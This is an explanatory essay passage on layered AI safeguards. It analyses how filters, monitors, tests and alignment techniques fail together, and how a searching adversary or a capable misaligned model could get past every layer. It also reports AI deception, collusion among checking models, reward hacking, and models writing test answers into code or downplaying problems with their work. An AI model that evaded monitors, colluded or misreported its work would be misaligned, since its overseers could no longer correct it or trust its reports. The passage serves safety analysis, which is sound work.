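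where the variance measures how much the failure rate differs from one situation to another. It can't be negative, so for layers that find the same situations hard, independence is the best possible case. They reach it only if every situation is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

With coins the correction is small, but with safeguards it can be huge. Suppose each of several layers fails 10% of the time on average, and most of these failures fall in one hard tenth of situations. There each layer fails 90% of the time. In the other nine tenths it fails only 1.11% of the time. For two layers,

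0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.0111² = 0.081

so both fail 8.1% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same answer, with 1% from the squared average and 7.1% from the variance. Three layers fail together 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% under independence. The second and third layers have together cut the risk by barely a quarter. It would take 22 such layers to do as well as two independent ones.

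In chain-rule terms, the first layer fails 10% of the time. When it does, the situation is very probably one of the hard ones, so the second layer fails 81% of the time and, when both have failed, the third fails 90% of the time. An AI developer could easily be in this position. Darapaneni and colleagues describe input and output filters that both fail to parse Telugu, an Indian language, when users type it in Latin letters. For those users, the insurer's two filters miss the same things, even if its English results look good.

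Extra versions still help in Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, but far less than the simple product suggests. They assumed a population of programs that fail on average two times in 10,000, with no input on which more than a tenth of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it would need seventeen.

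In another of their examples, a few inputs cause most of the programmers' versions to fail. As versions are added, a majority vote becomes more likely to give the wrong answer on those inputs, and past seven versions the system gets slightly worse overall. Adding layers to a defense in depth does not make it worse in this way, because one working layer is enough. But it cannot reduce the failure rate below the share of situations in which every layer is certain to fail.

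### Different layers, different hard situations

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all the teams as alike, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams work by different methods, which may make different inputs hard. One team might have to use a different programming language, for example, or a different way of testing. The formula for two versions becomes

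p(both fail) = (average rate of 1) × (average rate of 2) + covariance of the two rates

The covariance is positive if the two versions tend to do badly in the same situations, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. A negative covariance makes joint failure rarer than if the versions failed independently.

Take the same three layers, each failing 90% of the time in its hard tenth and 1.11% elsewhere, but give each a different hard tenth. Wherever one layer is weak, the other two are strong. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from occasions when one layer fails in its hard tenth and both of the others happen to fail as well:

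3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0111² ≈ 0.00003

The three layers now fail together about 0.003% of the time, even though each still fails 10% of the time. That is roughly thirty times less often than if their failures were independent, and 2,000 times less often than when the same tenth of cases was hard for all three.

Between these extremes, a little overlap does a lot of damage. In every row below, each layer fails 10% of the time on average.

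| Where the hard situations lie | All three layers fail |
|---|---|
| The same tenth for all three | 7.3% |
| 1% of situations hard for all three, another 9% hard for each layer alone | 0.73% |
| Independent failures | 0.1% |
| A different tenth for each | 0.003% |

In the second row, the layers share only a tenth of their hard situations, yet they fail together more than 200 times as often as layers that share none. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, how much the holes overlap matters more than how many there are. Even if each layer failed 20% of the time, with 90% failure in a hard fifth of situations that it shares with no other layer and 2.5% elsewhere, all three would fail together only about 0.03% of the time. Each of these layers fails much more often than those in the first row, but the stack is about 200 times safer.

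Ordinary improvement can make each layer fail less often without making all the layers fail together less often. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Suppose the developer in the second row finds and fixes every failure outside the shared 1% of situations. Each layer's failure rate drops from 10% to 0.9%, but the chance that all three fail stays at 0.73%. Multiplying the new rates would give less than one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. The shared failures could easily survive if the developer tests every layer on the same cases, because the failures that remain will be the ones those cases don't cover.

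The most different layer isn't always the best choice. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second method may fail in quite different places from the first but be so unreliable that two versions built by the first method would do better. When the two methods are about equally good, mixing them is likely to work better for a system that needs only one working version. For instance, an AI developer might build its input and output filters from different families of models.

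In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming, in a real application, that layers have negative covariance and so fail together less often than independent layers would. If someone could justify it, the simple product of the layers' failure probabilities would be a cautious estimate, since the true risk would be lower. The researchers also stress that these results are averages over all the programs that teams might have written. The failures of two particular layers may overlap much more or much less than those of the average pair, and a developer can find out which only by looking at where its own layers fail.

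## Testing whether layers fail together

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electric grid, and its backup diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded the low-lying rooms that held most of the generators and the electrical panels that carried their power. Three reactors melted down. One generator, at reactor 6, kept running. It stood on higher ground, was cooled by air instead of seawater, and supplied enough power to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

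Testing those generators one at a time would have shown how often each failed to start, but not that one wave could stop nearly all of them. A list of what they had in common would have been more useful, since it would have included the low-lying rooms and the planners' assumption about how high a tsunami could be. For AI safeguards, a developer can begin with such a list and then take measurements:

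1. List what the layers share.
2. Run the layers on the same cases, count how often they fail together, and compare the count with the product of their separate failure rates.
3. Repeat the count on hard cases.
4. Test the whole stack from end to end.

### What the layers share

| Shared by the layers | How it could make them fail together |
|---|---|
| Base model | A monitor built on the same model as the agent overlooks the mistakes the agent tends to make |
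| Training data | Models from two companies learn the same misconception from the same public text |
| Staff | One team writes both the training examples and the tests, and the same danger occurs to nobody in either |
| Assumptions | Every layer takes for granted that the agent can't edit its own logs |
| Power to act | Three monitors all alert one reviewer, who is asleep |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a more detailed list of what can make layers fail together when AI models write software, defend it and attack it to find flaws. Buying the monitor from another company gives limited protection, because the two companies' models have usually learned from much of the same public data. A rule-based code checker or a mathematical proof differs more from a language model and doesn't share its blind spots, at least for the kinds of fault it covers. The list also includes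 the written specification that the layers check against, because if it is wrong, a program can pass every check and still do harm.

The list is only a guide to where to look, and it omits connections that nobody has made public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer on multiple-choice questions. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no announced link between them. A developer who paired these models for variety would have discovered this overlap only by measuring it.

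### Counting joint failures

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 dangerous requests through an input filter and an output filter. The input filter misses 500 of them, or 5%, and the output filter misses 400, or 4%. If the filters failed independently, both would miss about

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 20

requests. Suppose the real count is 150. That is 7.5 times the prediction, and it means that the output filter misses 30% of the requests that get past the input filter. The 30% belongs in the chain rule, where the developer might otherwise have put 4%.

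The developer has to run each filter on all 10,000 requests, including those the other would have blocked. If the developer ends each test as soon as one filter catches the request, the output filter is never tested on the easy requests that the input filter catches, and the developer has no separate failure rate for the comparison.

Splitting the requests by difficulty helps explain the excess. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are hard, and that the input filter misses 400 of these, the output filter misses 300, and both miss 140. If the filters failed independently within the hard group, we would expect 400 × 300 / 1,000 = 120 joint misses, which is close to 140. The filters therefore fail together mostly because the same requests are hard for both, and the developer should find out what makes them hard. A count far above 120 would have suggested a more specific cause, such as a shared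 base model. Both filters miss 14% of the hard requests, compared with 1.5% of all requests, and the higher rate matters more if real dangers tend to resemble the hard cases.

The better the layers are, the less a test of this size can show about whether they fail independently. If each filter missed only one request in a thousand, independence would predict one joint miss in a million. A developer who saw no joint misses in 10,000 tests could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about three in 10,000, which is still 300 times the prediction. Butler and Finelli likewise argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs.

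The end-to-end test covers the connections between layers. A monitor and a shutdown procedure may both pass their own tests even though the alert that should connect them goes to an address nobody reads. The developer stages complete attempts to cause the harm, with the system running normally and the usual staff on duty, and counts how many succeed. The developer can also switch off one layer at a time to see whether the others still stop the attempt. Alignment training can't be switched off this way, but the developer can substitute a model it deliberately trained to misbehave.

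### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee's theory showed that separately written programs could fail together. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), found out how often they did. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who objects to the Swiss cheese model.)

The researchers had 27 students at two universities write the same program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers used a different set for each version to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any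 of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

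Some pairs were much worse than that average. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, from the other university, failed on every one of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. On this evidence, version 20 would be worthless as a backup for version 8. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never together with version 8 or any other version from version 8's university, so it would have been a perfect backup for any of them on these million inputs. Someone choosing between versions 20 and 24 would have needed the joint failure counts for each pair, because both came from the same group of students and both worked more than 99.9% of the time.

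About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in two or more versions. For example, the specification required the program to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student independently forgot about 180 degrees. As a result, one version failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Nobody had copied, and the researchers didn't think the specification was at fault.

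Inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the shared faults. Although 21 of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other versions. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used one problem and short programs, of about 300 to 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, not that several versions are useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they again describe the independence of failures as the one aspect they had examined.

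### The same question for AI-written code

Forty years later, AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

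The ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess among the students, but the count behind it treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which eighteen fail. Among the 13 Pascal programs, the researchers counted 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes concluded that points didn't fit when they did. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

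Ron and colleagues tested whether redundancy still helped by forming every possible team of three programs and letting each team vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team, and the researchers conclude that the method is useful even though the failures are correlated.

That is correct as an average, but most of the improvement has little to do with the shared mistake. The published totals fit a pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and a single bad program fails on 10,469. Voting works well against the bad program because the other two programs on its team outvote it. But if a team includes at least two of the 18, the shared mistake wins the vote. On this reconstruction, that happens in 31% of teams, only slightly below the 37.5% chance that a single program picked at random is one of the 18, so adding two programs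 does very little about the mistake that most needs catching.

A stack of layers would do better than a vote. If the system stopped and called in a person whenever the team's three programs disagreed, the shared mistake would get through only when all three made it, which is true of about 5% of the teams. There would also be more false alarms. The 5% figure assumes that teams are chosen at random, so it doesn't apply to a developer who builds all three layers on one model.

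One specification can't show how common such mistakes are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. The study left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, and programs that couldn't pass three basic tests. On average, 66% of the program pairs for each problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain.

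Voting among five programs raised the rate of completely solved problems from 88% for a single program to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing only the prompt made almost no difference, so a developer who wants variety has reason to change the model first.

But no combination did better than the best single model. The strongest pair of models reached 97%, and one member of that pair, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. Given the choice, a developer would have done better to use GPT-OSS for everything. (The researchers didn't include the largest models of the time, partly because of the cost.)

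They also compared ordinary tests with edge cases, such as the largest input a problem permits. Their overlap score, which would be zero if the programs failed independently, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Much of that rise may come from the larger number of edge cases. The score is measured in standard deviations, so it grows with the number of tests even when the degree of overlap stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, which alone would raise 2.04 to about 3.0. The programs clearly fail together on edge cases, but perhaps only slightly more than on ordinary tests.

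The researchers then read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, most of the 34 programs had the same underlying fault, even though the group showed 16 different patterns of failure. The task was to decide which values on a grid were connected, which depends on the grid's layout, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as its size. Different inputs might have made them all fail at once. A low count of joint failures is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the tests may have missed the inputs that expose a shared fault.

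### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

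Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers didn't establish why, but harder questions explained little of the trend. Using a different type of neural network may not be enough to avoid it.

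Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developer and similar size.

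Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement, because a good exam question has one wrong answer that is more plausible than the others. Some of the 60% agreement must therefore come from the questions. This matters for explaining the agreement, but much less for using two models to check each other, because both can miss the same error whatever the cause.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend for programs, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. They compared which tests a program failed, while the other two studies compared answers to multiple-choice questions, so both trends could be real. Neither trend shows whether stronger monitors would miss the same attacks.

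The highest figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise".

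This number probably overstates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two forecasters answer 50% every time. Their errors are both −0.5 when an event happens and both +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though all they share is ignorance of the future. Spiro takes the human range from earlier research. A fairer test would give human forecasters the same questions and calculate their correlation in the same way.

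### When one AI checks another

Developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another, which works less well when the two models make the same mistakes. If the checker has no answer key and relies on its own knowledge, it marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

Goel and colleagues measured the effect with nine models as judges. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores (an average correlation of 0.84), and the relationship held, though more weakly, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges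 overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrate more accurate ones, because a judge can't recognize the right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

For a safety argument, it follows that a monitor's failure rate depends on whose behavior it is watching. Ghanem proposes a ratio to capture this:

(share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted flaws that it misses)

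Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the flaws that testers plant in code, but 20% of those that the coding agent produces itself. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 4, so a developer who quotes the 5% understates the miss rate for the agent's own flaws by a factor of four. A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the monitor fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means that the monitor is particularly good at catching this agent's flaws.

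The ratio is hard to measure because it requires knowing about the flaws that the monitor missed. If the developer uses a second model from the same family to find flaws, the flaws that both models miss are left out of the calculation and the ratio comes out too low. It would be better to use human experts or rule-based tools. Ghanem warns that people can lose their independence too, for instance when a reviewer reads the machine's assessment before forming a view. Ghanem's larger claim, that models with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and attack software, is still a hypothesis.

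An AI checker that shares half of a model's blind spots can still be useful, because it catches the rest. But the evidence suggests choosing a checker partly for its differences from the model, and measuring its failure rate on that model's actual mistakes.

### What the counts leave out

All of these studies draw their cases from a fixed set or at random, so they estimate how often layers fail together by accident. An attacker would deliberately choose the 419 inputs. The AI's own power could also make layers fail together. Millidge concedes in *The solution to alignment is many not one* that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break all of them at once.

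Counting joint failures works better for some kinds of layer than for others. A developer can run two filters on the same 10,000 requests and count how often both fail. But alignment training produces one model, which either has a hidden fault or doesn't, and the developer can't train 10,000 models to see how often the training and the monitor fail together. The developer has to reason instead about the conditions under which each would fail.

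### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai do this for alignment techniques. Their matrix has seven techniques as rows and seven failure modes as columns. Three of the techniques are close relatives:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method, in which people judge the model's outputs.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gives much of the judging to another model, which follows written principles.
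- Weak-to-strong training uses the judgments of a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

The other four differ more from current practice. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, and the combined result trains a stronger one.

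The failure modes are conditions in the world or in the AI:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AIs that should check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
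- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** what a model learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai filled in the cells by argument rather than experiment, asking for each one whether the technique depends on the condition being absent. For example, RLHF does not depend on the absence of collusion, because its feedback comes directly from people, but RLAIF does, because the model giving the feedback could cooperate with the model in training.

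| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| RLAIF | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Debate | ? | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
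| Representation engineering | – | – | Prone | – | – | – | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | – | – | – | – | – | Prone |

The first three rows differ only in the cell about collusion. All three techniques start with a model that has already learned most of its abilities from large amounts of text, then adjust it using judgments of its outputs. Developers already work this way, so the techniques take little extra effort to adopt. But a model that learned to deceive before the adjustment began can fool any of the three, and if nobody can tell good outputs from bad ones, none of them has a reliable training signal. Five conditions still defeat the whole set when a developer uses all three, as many as defeat RLHF alone.

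Six of the seven techniques are prone to dangerous generalization, because each shapes a neural network in a limited range of situations and then relies on the result elsewhere. A model might learn to be honest only in situations like those in training. Representation engineering, which trains against deceptive patterns, could teach the model to deceive in ways that the method doesn't detect. Dung and Mai exempt Scientist AI because it aims to remove goals altogether and so has no alignment training to generalize from. This exemption is questionable, because they mark down iterated amplification for using neural networks that may generalize unexpectedly, and by their own description Scientist AI would also be a neural network.

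A reader can check a stack of techniques by looking for columns of the matrix in which every technique is prone to failure. Debate and representation engineering share only one such column, generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. But this check finds only single conditions that defeat every technique, and two conditions can hold at once. If models both deceive early and collude, representation engineering fails because of the early deception and debate fails because of the collusion, although the two techniques share neither weakness. The matrix also doesn't show how likely each failure is, since "prone" means only that the chance is not negligible.

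Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their text and table are inconsistent in places. They write that AIs working on different subtasks in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark the technique as prone to neither. In the table and the detailed analysis, representation engineering is prone to dangerous generalization, but in the later discussion its only weakness is deception. For Scientist AI, capability is a failure mode in the text but has a question mark in the table. All three inconsistencies were in their 2025 preprint and remain in the version they published in July 2026.

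The cells for iterated amplification matter most. The printed matrix gives it two weaknesses, and Dung and Mai name it and Scientist AI as the techniques with the fewest. If the paper's text is right instead, iterated amplification has four weaknesses, more than representation engineering, which has two. A reader who wants to rely on the matrix should therefore check the argument behind each cell that affects their decision.

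The matrix deliberately leaves out testing and monitoring, but a developer can add them as rows. Suppose a model behaves well only when its situation looks like a test. This condition defeats both alignment training and pre-release testing, because the model looks safe in both. A monitor may still catch the model if it covers real use and the model can't distinguish monitored use from unmonitored use.

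## Deciding whether something is searching for the gap

A filter that misses one request in a million will rarely fail in ordinary use, but it gives no protection against someone who knows which request it misses. Accident calculations and joint failure counts are based on unselected situations, so they can be badly wrong when something is choosing which situations arise.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky used numbers to show the difference between random inputs and a deliberate search. A program that takes in one kilobyte at a time has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in every 10^2300. A computer that had read a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would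 have had no realistic chance of receiving one of them, but someone who understands the program may be able to work one out.

The security expert in the dialogue argues that optimization matters more than the presence of an enemy. This refines the philanthropist's conclusion that the problem is an enemy who may be cleverer than the programmer. An enemy's cleverness doesn't matter if no input makes the program misbehave. Anything that systematically selects for some outcome can push a program into states its designers never imagined. An AI agent that keeps trying commands until its task succeeds is doing this, even if it has no hostile intent.

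### The average and the maximum

Let f(s) be the chance that every layer fails in situation s. When situations arrive by accident,

risk = average of f(s) over the situations that arise

and when something searches for the gap,

risk = maximum of f(s) over the situations it can bring about

In the earlier example, each of three layers fails 90% of the time in a hard tenth of situations and 1.11% of the time elsewhere. If the same tenth is hard for all three, a searcher that targets it gets past all of them 0.9³ of the time, or 73%, compared with 7.3% for accidents. If each layer has a different hard tenth, the searcher can target only one of them and still needs the other two layers to fail, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.0111², or about 0.01%.

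| Where the hard situations lie | Risk from accidents | Risk from a search |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth for all three | 7.3% | 73% |
| 1% of situations hard for all three, another 9% hard for each layer alone | 0.73% | 73% |
| Hard tenths scattered independently, so that 0.1% of situations are hard for all three | 0.1% | 73% |
| No situation harder than any other | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A different tenth for each | 0.003% | 0.01% |

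Shrinking the overlap between the holes from a tenth of situations to a thousandth makes accidents 73 times rarer, but a search still defeats the stack if it can reach any situation where the holes overlap.

In both stacks with a 0.1% accident risk, the layers fail together exactly as often as independence predicts, so counting joint failures on random cases would not distinguish the stacks. But a search gets past one stack 73% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, so independence is not enough to protect against a search. The layers need to have no hard situations in common, and a developer can't establish that by random sampling, because the sample may not include any of the situations they share.

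Even the 73% figure applies only if the searcher can choose the kind of situation but not the exact input. A searcher who can choose exact inputs will look for one that all three layers miss every time. If the layers share a hard tenth, most inputs in it get past all three every time. If their hard tenths are separate, about one input in 9,000 gets through even in the searcher's best region, and whether that is rare enough to stop the searcher depends on how many tries the searcher gets.

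A search also makes large cut sets less reassuring. If an accident requires five minor flaws, each with a 1% chance of being present, the chance that all five coincide is one in ten billion, but a searcher may be able to arrange them one at a time. The dialogue quotes a case in which companies sent email from a made-up address at donotreply.com and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including automatic error messages that contained the original email, with details such as bank statements. Neither the made-up address nor the copied text would have done much harm alone.

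### One skill that beats every layer

If different situations are hard for different layers, a searcher has to solve several different problems. But the best-shot rule applies if the layers all pose the same problem at different levels of difficulty, as it does to attackers with ladders.

Suppose three layers would, on their own, stop 70%, 80% and 90% of attackers. If the layers failed independently, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%, of attackers would get past all three. But if the layers differ only in how much skill it takes to beat them, everyone who beats the best layer also beats the other two, and 10% get through. The combined failure rate is then the lowest of the individual rates instead of their product. Adding a fourth layer that stops 85% of attackers would leave the rate at 10%, while improving the best layer from 90% to 95% would halve it. A small firm with several cheap firewalls and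 virus scanners is in this position when a national intelligence agency attacks it using flaws that nobody else knows about.

Most real cases lie in between, since someone who picks locks well may be bad at fooling guards. A low wall can also slow an attacker down or set off an alarm, which the simple model leaves out.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, applies a similar objection to increasingly capable AI systems. OpenAI backs up its alignment training with testing, runtime safeguards, monitoring, and investigation and enforcement. If the training fails in a very capable model, Mowshowitz expects testing to become less reliable too, and expects the skills that get the model past one remaining safeguard to mostly get it past the others. The four extra layers might then be worth "maybe one effective 'reroll' at most", meaning one more independent chance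 to stop the failure. If each layer fails 10% of the time, four independent layers let through one case in 10,000, while a single reroll lets through one in ten.

Capability is a common cause in this argument, but unlike a flood, it increases with each new model. A joint failure rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. Mowshowitz still recommends the extra layers, particularly for human misuse and for strange but non-malicious failures, where they give people a chance to recover.

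The objection seems right about layers that a model could outsmart, such as a monitor that reads the model's explanations. It has less force against layers that can't be outsmarted, such as an unplugged network cable, although the model might persuade someone to plug the cable in.

### What the AI knows and what it wants

An AI searching for gaps in its safeguards may not know which tests, monitors and shutdown triggers its developer uses, and probing them could set off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit how much the AI can compute or remember, which makes it less able to defeat the others. Supporters of layering can therefore accept that a powerful enough AI would beat every layer given the chance, and still doubt that it would get the chance.

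How much this helps depends on what information developers keep from the model. Models learn from public text, and developers publish descriptions of their safeguards. A coding agent that works on the company's own software might also maintain the monitor. Anyone making a safety argument that relies on the AI's ignorance should therefore say what the AI doesn't know and who makes sure of it.

A searcher also needs a motive, so computer security may be a poor guide to alignment. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks this month may block hardly any next month, because attackers drop the methods that fail. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't become less effective in this way, since no intelligent opponent is adapting to it. Users may try to trick the finished model, but the model needn't want them to succeed. Extreme pain or hunger could also make almost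 any person behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is dangerous, partly because people try to avoid such situations. A well-trained AI might likewise try to avoid situations that would make it behave badly.

This is a good reply on behalf of the training, but it doesn't cover the layers behind it. In the 1% of cases where the training fails, the result could be the missing opponent, and testing and monitoring would then face a search. The risk becomes

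(chance that training fails) × (maximum chance that the other layers fail)

Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a model that searches for gaps, and two later layers together miss 81% of attempts in the hardest tenth of cases and almost none elsewhere. If the model finds the hard cases, the overall chance of failure is 1% × 81%, or about 0.8%. Using the average miss rate instead of the maximum would give only 0.08%. Training can succeed or fail by accident, but the later layers have to withstand an opponent. Much of the disagreement about security thinking is over how small the chance of producing that opponent is.

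MIRI also emphasizes the first number. An AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something, however sure its designers are that it will find nothing. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody is watching. Its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, so that they don't have to guess how fast it could improve.

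The same advice favors listing what an AI may do over listing what it may not. If the firm with the coding agent had allowed uploads only to destinations on an approved list, uploads to the forgotten repository would have been blocked from the start.

### Training as a search without an enemy

The other answer to the motive objection is that training can find a loophole without anyone being hostile. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, which can include exploiting a loophole. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that each contained a loophole, such as a score that could be tampered with or a model that graded its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

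Similar behavior occurs outside such games. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the answers to particular tests into a program or downplaying problems with their work. Redwood calls this misalignment "somewhat incoherent" but thinks it increasingly resembles a motive to perform well in training and evaluations.

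Still, RL is a much weaker search than an attacker who understands the system. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models in a puzzle world where the right action was sometimes rare. The models made their attempts in groups. In each training run, the model learned the rare action either everywhere or not at all, and the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed predicted the outcome. The model had even odds of learning the action when that number was about 35.

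If an exploit succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 35 successes take about 350,000 attempts, which a large developer can easily run. But an exploit as rare as Yudkowsky's misbehaving inputs would never come up. If that result holds for large models, RL alone will find the gaps that a model occasionally hits by chance, and finding the rest will take something with more insight. This is far from certain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 85 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

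Training could also give a model a motive that nobody chose. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Roughly, a trait spreads if attempts that show it tend to score better than the rest, whether or not the trait caused the higher score. For instance, if persistent attempts score well and persistence tends to come with ignoring boundaries, training could strengthen both. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during RL.

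Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. This is probably because a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every task, while a trick for one task earns it only on that task. Similarly, in *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

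Experiments on actual models have given conflicting results on whether RL makes models seek reward. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, worked with OpenAI on versions of one model from different stages of RL. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked whom it tried to please. Later versions sided more with the grader, and Apollo concludes that RL can produce models that act against their developers' intentions for the sake of reward. But vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, a model whose training stages are public, and didn't find it. The reason may be that Olmo's training was less varied, but that is a guess. For now, a safety argument can't assume either that RL creates a motive to search for gaps or that it doesn't.

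### How many tries the searcher gets

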